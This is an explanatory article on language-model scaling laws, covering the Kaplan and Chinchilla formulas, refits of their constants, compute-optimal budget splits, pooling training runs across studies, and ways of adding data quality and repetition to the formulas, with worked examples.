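# Scaling laws beyond model size and token count: adding data quality, training objective and hyper-parameters, and pooling runs across studies

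## What the standard scaling laws say and what they hold fixed

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the inputs to its training. For language models, these are usually the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model twice, so they train many small models, fit the formula to the results and extrapolate to the large one. The two best-known laws, from 2020 and 2022, leave out text quality, the training objective and settings such as the learning rate, although all of these affect the result. Much later research either adds such factors to the formula or compares runs from many groups to estimate their effects.

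### Pre-training, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. N is the number of parameters. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the network learns from a large body of text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. D is the number of tokens the network processes during pre-training.

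The loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of held-out text, which is text not used in training. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens have a geometric mean of e^−2, about 14%.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it by counting. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and so

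C ≈ 6ND

The approximation is good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in more detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and each count was within about 10% of the approximation. Under the approximation, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model's size must halve the number of training tokens.

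### The two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that when only one input limits performance, the loss falls as a power of that input:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α_K, with α_K ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

L(D) = (D_c/D)^β_K, with β_K ≈ 0.095 and D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13

(Their own symbols for the two exponents are α_N and α_D.) Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. A single equation covers the case in which both inputs matter:

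L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_K/β_K) + D_c/D]^β_K

The formula reduces to the first law when the number of tokens is unlimited, because the second term in the bracket vanishes, and to the second law when model size is unlimited. N here excludes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without them. Kaplan and colleagues warned that N_c and D_c depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

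Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed a different form, the two-input law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which more parameters and tokens cannot remove. Text is not fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor would have a loss of E per token. The second term exists because a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The third exists because the optimiser takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, so training is never perfect.

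The exponent in each of these two terms sets how fast the term shrinks with scale. With the published α of 0.34, doubling N shrinks the parameter term by 21%, and halving the term takes 7.7 times as many parameters. With the published β of 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. The coefficients A and B set the size of the terms, but they mean little on their own. A is the value of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, which is far outside any real data. Also, a slightly larger exponent with a much larger coefficient can produce nearly the same curve over the range anyone has tested.

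The two forms differ in more than notation. Kaplan's has no floor, so the predicted loss drifts towards zero as both inputs grow, although his team acknowledged that the real loss must flatten out first. His form also couples the inputs, so that the benefit of extra tokens depends on the size of the model. Hoffmann's simply adds the two terms, and an extra trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. (The groups also gave conflicting advice on how to split a budget, largely because of differences in how they trained and counted.)

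Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the additive assumption on two grids of training runs and found that raising N and D together lowers the loss slightly more than the separate gains add up to. The additive law was off by 0.8% on average within the range of the data, but on held-out runs that were larger in both N and D, the error grew to 2.5% on one grid and 5.2% on the other. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k, which brings back a Kaplan-style coupling, cut the held-out errors to 2.3% and 0.7% respectively. The additive form is still the usual starting point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen extensions that add or change terms in it to cover factors ranging from repeated data to the choice of optimiser.

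### A worked example

DeepMind trained two models with similar compute and very different proportions. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test its analysis, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The constants printed in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher they give

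L = 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

and for Chinchilla 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. In both cases the irreducible loss makes up about 85% of the total. Of the part that scale can still remove, the data term dominates. It is nearly five times the parameter term for Gopher and twice the parameter term for Chinchilla. Gopher was short of text, and moving compute from parameters to tokens cost 0.031 in one term and saved 0.088 in the other. The real models bore this out: Chinchilla had the lower loss on every subset of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts.

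Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the same formula. Their constants differ from the original ones, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Part of the difference comes from rounding. The original β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest comes from the original optimiser stopping before it had found the best fit, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports another fit to the recovered data, with almost the same constants as the 2024 refit.

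| Constants | Model | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in 2022 | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Printed in 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refitted in 2024 | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Refitted in 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict nearly the same total loss, but the data term falls by about half from the first to the second, and a larger E offsets most of that decrease. A set of runs can therefore determine the sum quite well without determining how much each term contributes, which matters when interpreting a fitted constant as a property of the data or the model.

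### The compute-optimal split

The law also tells a developer how to divide a fixed budget. The compute-optimal split is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest predicted loss for a given C. To find it, put D = C/(6N) into the law, so that only N is left:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. The minimum lies where the two effects cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

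α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the optimum, then, the parameter term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). It may look odd that β, the data exponent, sits on top in the formula for model size. But a large β means that the data term shrinks quickly, so a modest increase in tokens is enough and the rest of the new compute can go into parameters.

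The printed constants give a ≈ 0.45 and the refitted ones give a ≈ 0.51. With the refitted value, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens, close to an even split. The balance condition can also test whether Chinchilla itself was optimal. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum. With the printed constants, the sides are 0.028 and 0.046, so the model should have been even smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues make the same point with ratios. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own fit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

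"Optimal" here refers only to training compute. A smaller model needs less compute to run afterwards. Czech and colleagues note that developers of small and medium-sized production models usually train past the compute-optimal point on purpose, while the largest models often stay near it.

### How researchers fit the constants

A scaling law is fitted to a model family, a set of models that share architecture, data and training recipe and differ only in N and D. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines the term in much the same way. Each run gives one triple of N, D and final loss, and fitting means finding the five constants that bring the formula closest to all the triples.

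Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses for each run. They scored each difference with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few failed runs would not dominate the fit. A numerical search then adjusted the constants step by step to lower the total score. Because such a search can stop at a local minimum, they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points (five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B) and kept the best result.

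A popular shortcut estimates the exponent a without recovering E, A or B. For each of a few compute budgets, the researcher trains models of several sizes, fits a parabola to their losses and takes its lowest point as the best size. The slope of a line through those best sizes, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, is a. Hoffmann's team got a = 0.49 this way. Czech and colleagues showed that the method misplaces the optimum whenever α and β differ, even on data without noise, because the true curve is not a parabola.

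A few dozen or a few hundred runs also determine the five constants less precisely than a single published fit suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of runs for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard search had missed the best fit, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed 75-fold. Readers often cannot check a fit for themselves, because only 28 of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* described their fitting procedure.

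### What was the same in every run

A recipe is everything developers choose for a training run other than N and D. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers typically study scaling laws with the recipe held constant. The five constants therefore describe one recipe, and the formula doesn't show how they would change under another. The runs behind the two standard laws had the following in common.

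- **Dataset.** Kaplan's team used WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Hoffmann's main fit used MassiveText, a fixed mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. His runs also stayed within a single pass over the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats this as a built-in assumption of the law, which fails when text is scarce and developers repeat it.
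- **Tokenizer.** Each group kept to one. Kaplan's had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A different vocabulary changes what counts as a token, and with it both D and the loss per token.
- **Training objective.** This is the quantity that training minimises, and in every run it was next-token loss.
- **Optimiser.** Kaplan's team used Adam, a standard algorithm, and switched to the less memory-hungry Adafactor for models above one billion parameters. Hoffmann's team took settings of this kind from earlier work and rules of thumb, and gave them no term in the law.
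- **Learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. Kaplan's standard schedule raised it over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. Hoffmann's lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve whose length matched the run, so the rule was constant while the schedule itself varied with D.
- **Shape.** All the models in Hoffmann's fit were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and they grew deeper and wider together, from 8 layers at 44 million parameters to 47 layers at 16 billion. Kaplan's team did vary the shape at fixed N, and found that the loss moved by only a few percent over a wide range.

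## The case for a law with more inputs, fitted to shared runs

Developers change their training recipes often. In 2019 the leading open recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the matching public dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025 the leading open recipe was OLMo-2, which differs from GPT-2 in its optimiser settings, position encoding and normalisation. The matching dataset was UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection of web pages. A law fitted to the 2019 recipe predicts the same loss for both generations at the same model size (N) and token count (D), so a forecast based on it misses any progress that came from the recipe.

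That progress appears to be large. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, a team combined seven model recipes with seven datasets, all from 2019 to 2025, and scored the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Beren Millidge had already argued from practical experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data matters far more than most changes to algorithms, "something that pure scaling and flop-based analyses miss". The experiment used small models, though, and the team suspects that data quality matters less for large ones, which have spare capacity.

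A developer planning a single large run can avoid the problem by refitting the law to small runs with the new recipe. Someone forecasting several years ahead cannot, because the recipe doesn't exist yet. A developer choosing among many recipes could do it in principle, but would need a separate set of small runs for each.

Jaime Sevilla, of the forecasting group Epoch, raised the questions underlying this case in *Some open questions of AI forecasting* (January 2024), a short list for would-be researchers. He asked how to weigh data quality, so that one could say how many tokens from Reddit are worth a given number from Wikipedia. He asked which inputs other than compute help to predict a system's performance, and suggested the labour that goes into a project as one candidate. He also asked how wrong it is to treat an innovation as a fixed multiplier on compute, the usual practice, which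 assumes that the innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

### Three ways a factor can enter the formula

In the two-input law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, changing one thing about a reference recipe may shift E, rescale A or B, or alter one of the exponents.

If E falls by δ, the loss falls by δ at every N and D, but the compute saved still grows with scale. As the old recipe's loss approaches the old E, each further reduction takes more compute, so matching the new recipe takes ever more compute. Once the new recipe's loss drops below the old E, the old recipe can't match it with any amount of compute. E also shifts when researchers change the test text or tokenizer, because this changes how hard the prediction task is without making any model better.

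A change in B is equivalent to a change in the number of tokens, because

B/(qD)^β = (B/q^β)/D^β

Dividing B by q^β has the same effect as multiplying D by q. With the 2024 refit's β of 0.366, lowering B by 10% has the same effect as training on a third more tokens (q = 1.33). The new recipe reaches any given loss with the same N and D/q tokens, so it uses 1/q of the compute (about 6ND) at any model size. Similarly, a change in A acts as a multiplier on N. The fixed multiplier that Sevilla questioned is therefore correct for any factor that only rescales a coefficient.

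It fails when an exponent changes. Suppose the new recipe has coefficient B′ and exponent β′. Setting the two data terms equal shows how many tokens the old recipe needs for each token of the new one:

D_old/D_new = (B/B′)^(1/β) · D_new^(β′/β − 1)

If β′ is larger than β, the ratio grows with the amount of data. For example, raising β from 0.366 to 0.40 increases the ratio by 24% for every tenfold increase in tokens. If B′ is also larger than B, the new recipe has the larger, and so worse, data term until D passes (B′/B)^(1/(β′ − β)), and a developer who compares the two recipes below that point will choose the wrong one.

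Early experiments suggested that most improvements change only the coefficient of a scaling law, not its exponent. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that better architectures and optimisers lowered the error in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition but left the exponent unchanged. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found much the same for machine translation, with datasets of 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. One exponent fitted several architectures, as well as filtered text and text with added noise, so a fixed factor of extra data could make up for a slightly worse architecture or training data. Back-translated text, in which a model has written one side of each sentence pair, had a markedly worse exponent.

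*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct answer to Sevilla. It compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced, by measuring the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reduce this excess to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. By contrast, undoing four improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

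Most innovations in their tests therefore save a fixed factor of compute, but the exceptions may account for most of the total. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 and attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the move from Kaplan's advice on splitting a budget to Hoffmann's. Sevilla had cited the second change as an example of a new exponent, but its benefit can grow without any change in the law's constants, because a developer who follows the wrong rule ends up further from the best split as the budget rises. The 88% figure is shaky, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude.

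### What a full grid would cost

To learn which constants a factor changes, researchers need runs at several scales for every version of that factor. Consider ten datasets, four training objectives and five settings of one hyper-parameter. They combine into 200 recipes, and five runs for each recipe make

10 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 runs

The law has five constants, so fitting it takes at least five runs per recipe, and using only five leaves none to check the fit. Hoffmann's team used more than 400 runs for a single recipe, and the same number per recipe here would take 80,000. Adding another factor with five versions multiplies the number of runs needed by five in either case.

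Much smaller studies have already taken a lot of computing time. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time. Bansal and colleagues needed about 25,000 hours on Google's TPUv3 chips to produce curves for 20 set-ups, with ten dataset sizes each.

Varying one factor at a time from a baseline reduces the 200 recipes to 17 and the 1,000 runs to 85, but the results describe the other 183 recipes only if separate gains combine in a simple way. Compute gains often don't. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold reduction. The figures in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* show a similar gap. The separate gains from data and model recipe multiply to about 44, while the joint gain, reported as 1.57 times a year, compounds to about 15 over the six years.

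In the same experiment, the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores across the 49 combinations of data and model recipe. The team trained each combination only once at that budget, so some of the remaining 12% is noise. A formula without interactions may therefore predict scores tolerably well, even where it fails to predict compute savings.

Small runs can also miss the changes that matter most at scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A thousand small runs might measure the coefficients well but reveal little about the exponents.

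### The proposal to pool runs

Many groups have already paid for runs that would fill parts of such a grid. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gathered 17,805 records from public experiment trackers, model repositories and an archive of training logs. They cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and not every record is an independent experiment. Pooling means fitting one statistical model to runs like these from several families or research groups. A simple version extends the two-input law:

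L_i = E + A·e^(−u·x_i)/N_i^α + B·e^(−v·x_i)/D_i^β

Here x_i lists the features of run i's recipe, and the weights in u and v determine how much each feature lowers the two coefficients. For the grid above, each coefficient needs 16 weights: nine for the datasets other than the reference one, three for the objectives and four for the settings. With the five original constants, there are 37 numbers to estimate. Fitting the 200 recipes separately would require 1,000. Since every run helps to determine the shared constants, no group has to cover the whole grid.

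Researchers were pooling results before anyone set out the full proposal. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a law of this kind to about 231 models, using data from some 200 papers and from their own evaluations. They adapted the approach from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of computer vision. Their only recipe feature was the publication date, which they used as a proxy for every improvement in algorithms and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Later in 2024, Choshen and colleagues released an archive of training losses for meta-analysis, but they considered it unclear how to pool models that differ in discrete choices. Liu and colleagues recorded the design decisions behind openly released models and used them to predict benchmark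 scores.

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) made the most explicit proposal to pool runs, in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. They doubted that any simple formula could cover a whole recipe, so they fine-tuned a language model to predict a run's final loss from its full list of settings, using over 3,000 logs from two open projects. They called the predictor NCPL and wrote that, as more logs appear, "the community can build a shared NCPL from pooled data". Each group could then fine-tune the shared predictor on its own runs. Sevilla's list includes questions that pooling might answer, but no proposal to pool runs.

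### What pooling assumes

Pooling runs across studies makes up for missing runs with assumptions, one of which is that losses from different studies are comparable. Ho and colleagues therefore used only three standard test sets and gave each its own A and B. They also left E out of their preferred fit because their data could not determine its value. As a result, that fit can't detect a factor that works by shifting E.

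The groups' runs must also share some constants. Ho and colleagues used the same exponents for all their models. When they let the exponents vary, for instance over time, the fits predicted held-out models almost as well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 against about 0.91 for the preferred fit. Their data could barely distinguish a fixed saving from one that grows with scale, as Sevilla had asked. Zhang and colleagues assumed less. They fitted a separate two-input law to each project, trained the network to predict only the deviations from it, and included the project's name among the inputs. The name stands in for anything missing from the logs, including the dataset, so the predictor can adjust for a project's data without showing what was good or bad about it.

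Fitting such a law also requires runs whose training details were recorded. Ho and colleagues started with more than 400 models but could use only about 60% of them, because the rest lacked a usable test result, a date, a parameter count or a dataset size. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described the training set-up and 19 came with analysis code. In *AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, Sevilla, Ho and Heim complained that even papers in top journals seldom report the compute used, and proposed building a tool to measure it automatically. Sparse records limit what any method can learn from a run. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the settings and first fifth of a training run and had them forecast the rest. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on well-documented loss curves and 0.31 on sparsely logged community runs, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better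 than repeating the last value.

The recorded runs must then vary in the right ways. A predictor can't learn how much a bad learning rate hurts performance from runs that all used a good one, so Zhang and colleagues needed logs of poorly tuned runs, which researchers have little reason to publish. Factors that change together are confounded, meaning the fit credits one with the effect of another. A date is especially prone to this problem. Using it as the only recipe feature assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which a co-author of the 2024 estimate later called "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Runs from one group also resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent ones. Ho and colleagues allowed for this by keeping at most three models per paper.

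A pool of runs also covers only what people have tried. The logs that Zhang and colleagues used contain two choices of pre-training dataset and no mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their predictor was trained on runs of models with at most 430 million parameters and tested on models with up to 1.2 billion. They doubt that it can extrapolate to a new architecture or dataset, but they expect that training it further on a few runs of the new kind would allow some transfer, possibly with fewer resources than fitting a new law from scratch.

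## Data quality as an input: effective tokens, quality scores and mixture weights

Parameters and tokens can be counted, but "quality" covers several properties that can vary independently. Text may contain noise, such as garbled characters or scrambled sentences. It may also contain many copies of the same passage, cover few topics and styles, or differ from the text used to test the model. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang et al., 2026) adds grammatical complexity, formatting debris, factuality, fairness and safety, and notes that the definition usually depends on what the model is for. Improving one property can worsen another. A strict filter removes noise but leaves less text, so a developer who needs a fixed number of tokens has to repeat the remaining text more often.

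These properties have no common unit, so researchers measure quality by its effect. The number of effective tokens is the number of tokens from a reference dataset that would lower the loss as much as the tokens actually used. If D tokens of some text count as qD effective tokens, the data term becomes B/(qD)^β, which is the rescaling described in the previous section. The value of q depends on the reference dataset and the test text. A formula for q is useful for planning only if it gives the value before anyone trains the large model.

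### Repeated text

Repetition is the easiest of these properties to measure. Developers know how many unique tokens they have (U) and how many extra passes the model makes over them (R, which is zero for a single pass). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time it recurs. Adding up the passes gives approximately

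D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

and D′ then replaces D in the two-input law. The constant R* controls how quickly the value fades. Their fit put it at about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes over a dataset count as 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text and sixteen count as 10.5. No number of passes can count as more than 16.

The evidence came from training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over subsets of C4, a filtered web crawl. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. The same saturating formula also discounts parameters beyond the number suited to the amount of unique text.

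Because D′ never falls as R grows, the formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff's team saw this happen, for instance after 44 passes, and acknowledged that the formula leaves it out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* proposes a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Here repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but the last term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. This form explained 95% of the variation in loss on 81 multi-pass runs of up to 16 passes, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. On the 2023 runs, the figures were 94% and 87%. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also separates unique examples from the total seen and adds an overfitting term, but caps the loss at the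 level of a model that has learned nothing. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) takes up the explicit penalty and considers combining several models as another way to use scarce text.

The penalty law favours larger models and fewer passes, while Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. The 2026 reanalysis traced the disagreement to the basic constants in the 2023 law, which the team had taken from a fit to Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass losses, where repetition plays no part, while constants refitted to those single-pass runs explained 99%. The 2023 law's correction for excess parameters, meant to describe models too large for their data, had mostly been compensating for an error in the base law. With the refitted constants, the correction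 almost vanished and the recommendation reversed.

The fitted value of a repeated token also depends on the training settings. Weight decay, a hyper-parameter, limits memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. When the reanalysis team raised it tenfold, the fitted R* rose from 7.8 to 14.0 on the same dataset. A developer who treated R* as a property of the text would have attributed this improvement to the text instead of the change in weight decay.

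### Quality as an exponent

Repetition complicates the choice of a filter, because the best text is also the scarcest. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this trade-off in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They predicted the error y on image-recognition tasks after n training pairs:

y = a·n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, so −b corresponds to β, and a more negative b means each new pair is more useful. When training repeats the same pairs, b moves towards zero, halving over a fixed number of passes called the half-life. Each pool of data has its own b and half-life.

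The team ranked 128 million image–caption pairs from the web by a quality score, used each of the top four tenths as a separate pool, and trained on each pool for up to ten passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best pool and −0.10 for the worst. On fresh pairs, halving the reducible error would take about 47 times as many pairs from the best pool and about 1,000 times as many from the worst. But the best pool's utility fell quickly with repetition, and after the fourth pass it dropped below that of the worst pool.

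The best filter therefore depends on the training budget. Keeping the top 10% worked best for up to about 100 million pairs seen in training, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The team predicted these results without training on the combined pools. They averaged the pools' exponents and lengthened each half-life in proportion to the number of pools, since samples in a larger collection repeat less often.

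Goyal's team argue that a count of effective samples can't describe such a mixture, because the pools differ in exponent. The fitted exponents alone don't establish this, because the fit used the same a and d for every pool, so any difference between pools on first exposure had to appear in the exponent b. In Bansal and colleagues' translation experiments, filtering and noise left the exponent unchanged.

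### Scores computed from the text

Neither approach gives a value for a corpus on which nobody has trained. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, tried to calculate one from the text itself:

D_q = D·exp(c₁·diversity + c₂·syntheticity)

Diversity here is the text's size after gzip compression divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it scores low. Syntheticity is the reciprocal of perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The team measured it with an existing chat model, Llama-2 7B, on the theory that text a language model predicts easily resembles text written by one. D_q replaces D in a formula of the same shape as the two-input law, but the formula predicts average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks.

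The team fitted the constants to 210 results from models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and got c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64. The negative c₁ means that less diverse text is worth more per token. For one pair of samples, random web text scored 0.378 for diversity and 0.027 for syntheticity, while text that a language model had rewritten scored 0.286 and 0.131. The ratio of their values per token is

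exp(−12.8 × (0.286 − 0.378) + 0.64 × (0.131 − 0.027)) ≈ 3.4

so one rewritten token counts as about 3.4 random ones. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the rewritten text being more compressible. It would be a mistake to conclude that monotonous text is better. The rewriting prompt asked for reasoning problems or textbook prose, which suits the eight benchmarks, and the rewritten text happened to be less diverse as well.

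Other results in the paper also suggest that the formula is fragile. It explained 45% of the variation in accuracy. The models made between 9.5 and 48 passes over their data, but the formula has no term for repetition. A random 90% sample of one corpus scored 0.463 for diversity, while the full corpus scored 0.364. The formula makes a token in the full corpus worth 3.6 times as much as one in the sample, although the two datasets should be practically identical in quality.

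*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) describes another proxy, the perplexity gap, in its literature review. ScalingFilter, a 2024 method, runs a smaller and a larger model on the same document. The further the larger model's perplexity falls below the smaller model's, the higher the document scores. The scores rank documents for filtering, but converting the ranking into a number of tokens would still require training runs.

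### The quality parameter Q

Subramanyam and colleagues propose a single number, Q, which is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

The fitted exponent γ sets how sensitive the loss is to Q. The paper defines Q as either the fraction of the data that is free of corruption or e^(−Δ), where Δ is a "deficiency" that adds up noise, poor coverage, repetition and other faults.

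To control data quality, the team assigned ordinary text Q = 1 and corrupted some of it to lower Q. For language modelling, they trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. In a chosen share of the documents, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Q was the share of documents left intact, set at seven levels from 1 down to 0.5. For English-to-German translation, they used 500,000, 1 million or 2 million sentence pairs and blanked out half of the tokens in the chosen pairs. They ran each combination of data size and Q three times, for a total of 63 runs per task. Each task had only one model size, so the runs can't show whether the effect of Q depends on N.

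In the text with Q = 0.5, half of the documents are damaged but only a quarter of the tokens are random. Counting tokens instead of documents would make Q 0.75, and γ would have to be about 2.4 times as large to give the same loss. A published γ therefore means little without the rule used to assign Q.

To turn Q into a number of tokens, bring it inside the same power as D:

D^β·Q^γ = (D·Q^(γ/β))^β

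The number of effective tokens is therefore D·Q^(γ/β). For language modelling, the fitted values were β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401, which give an exponent of 1.01. The largest dataset contained 10.3 billion tokens, so at Q = 0.5 it was worth

10.3 × 0.5^1.01 ≈ 5.1 billion clean tokens

Under the fitted law, the damaged documents contribute almost nothing. For translation, the exponent is 0.69, and half-damaged text is equivalent to about 62% as many clean tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues noted that γ was below 1 in both tasks and concluded that effective data shrinks more slowly than Q. This is right for translation, but for language modelling it relies on mistaking γ for γ/β, which would make the same dataset equivalent to 7.8 billion clean tokens.

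The paper lists all of its losses, so readers can check the conversion. The table compares the average measured rise in loss when Q falls from 1 to 0.5 with the rise given by the fitted law.

| Training tokens | Measured rise in loss | Rise under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 billion | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10.3 billion | 0.087 | 0.050 |

The law fits the two smaller datasets well, but at 10.3 billion tokens the damage raises the loss by about 70% more than the law predicts. Fitting a curve of the form E + B/D^β to the three average losses on clean text puts the equivalent at about 3.5 billion clean tokens instead of 5.1 billion, though this estimate is rough because it uses only three points. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if damaged text also raised the floor on the loss. A model trained on random swaps learns to assign some probability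 to random tokens, and more text of the same kind doesn't correct this. As the data term shrinks, this fixed increase makes up more of the difference in loss.

### Artificial noise and real web text

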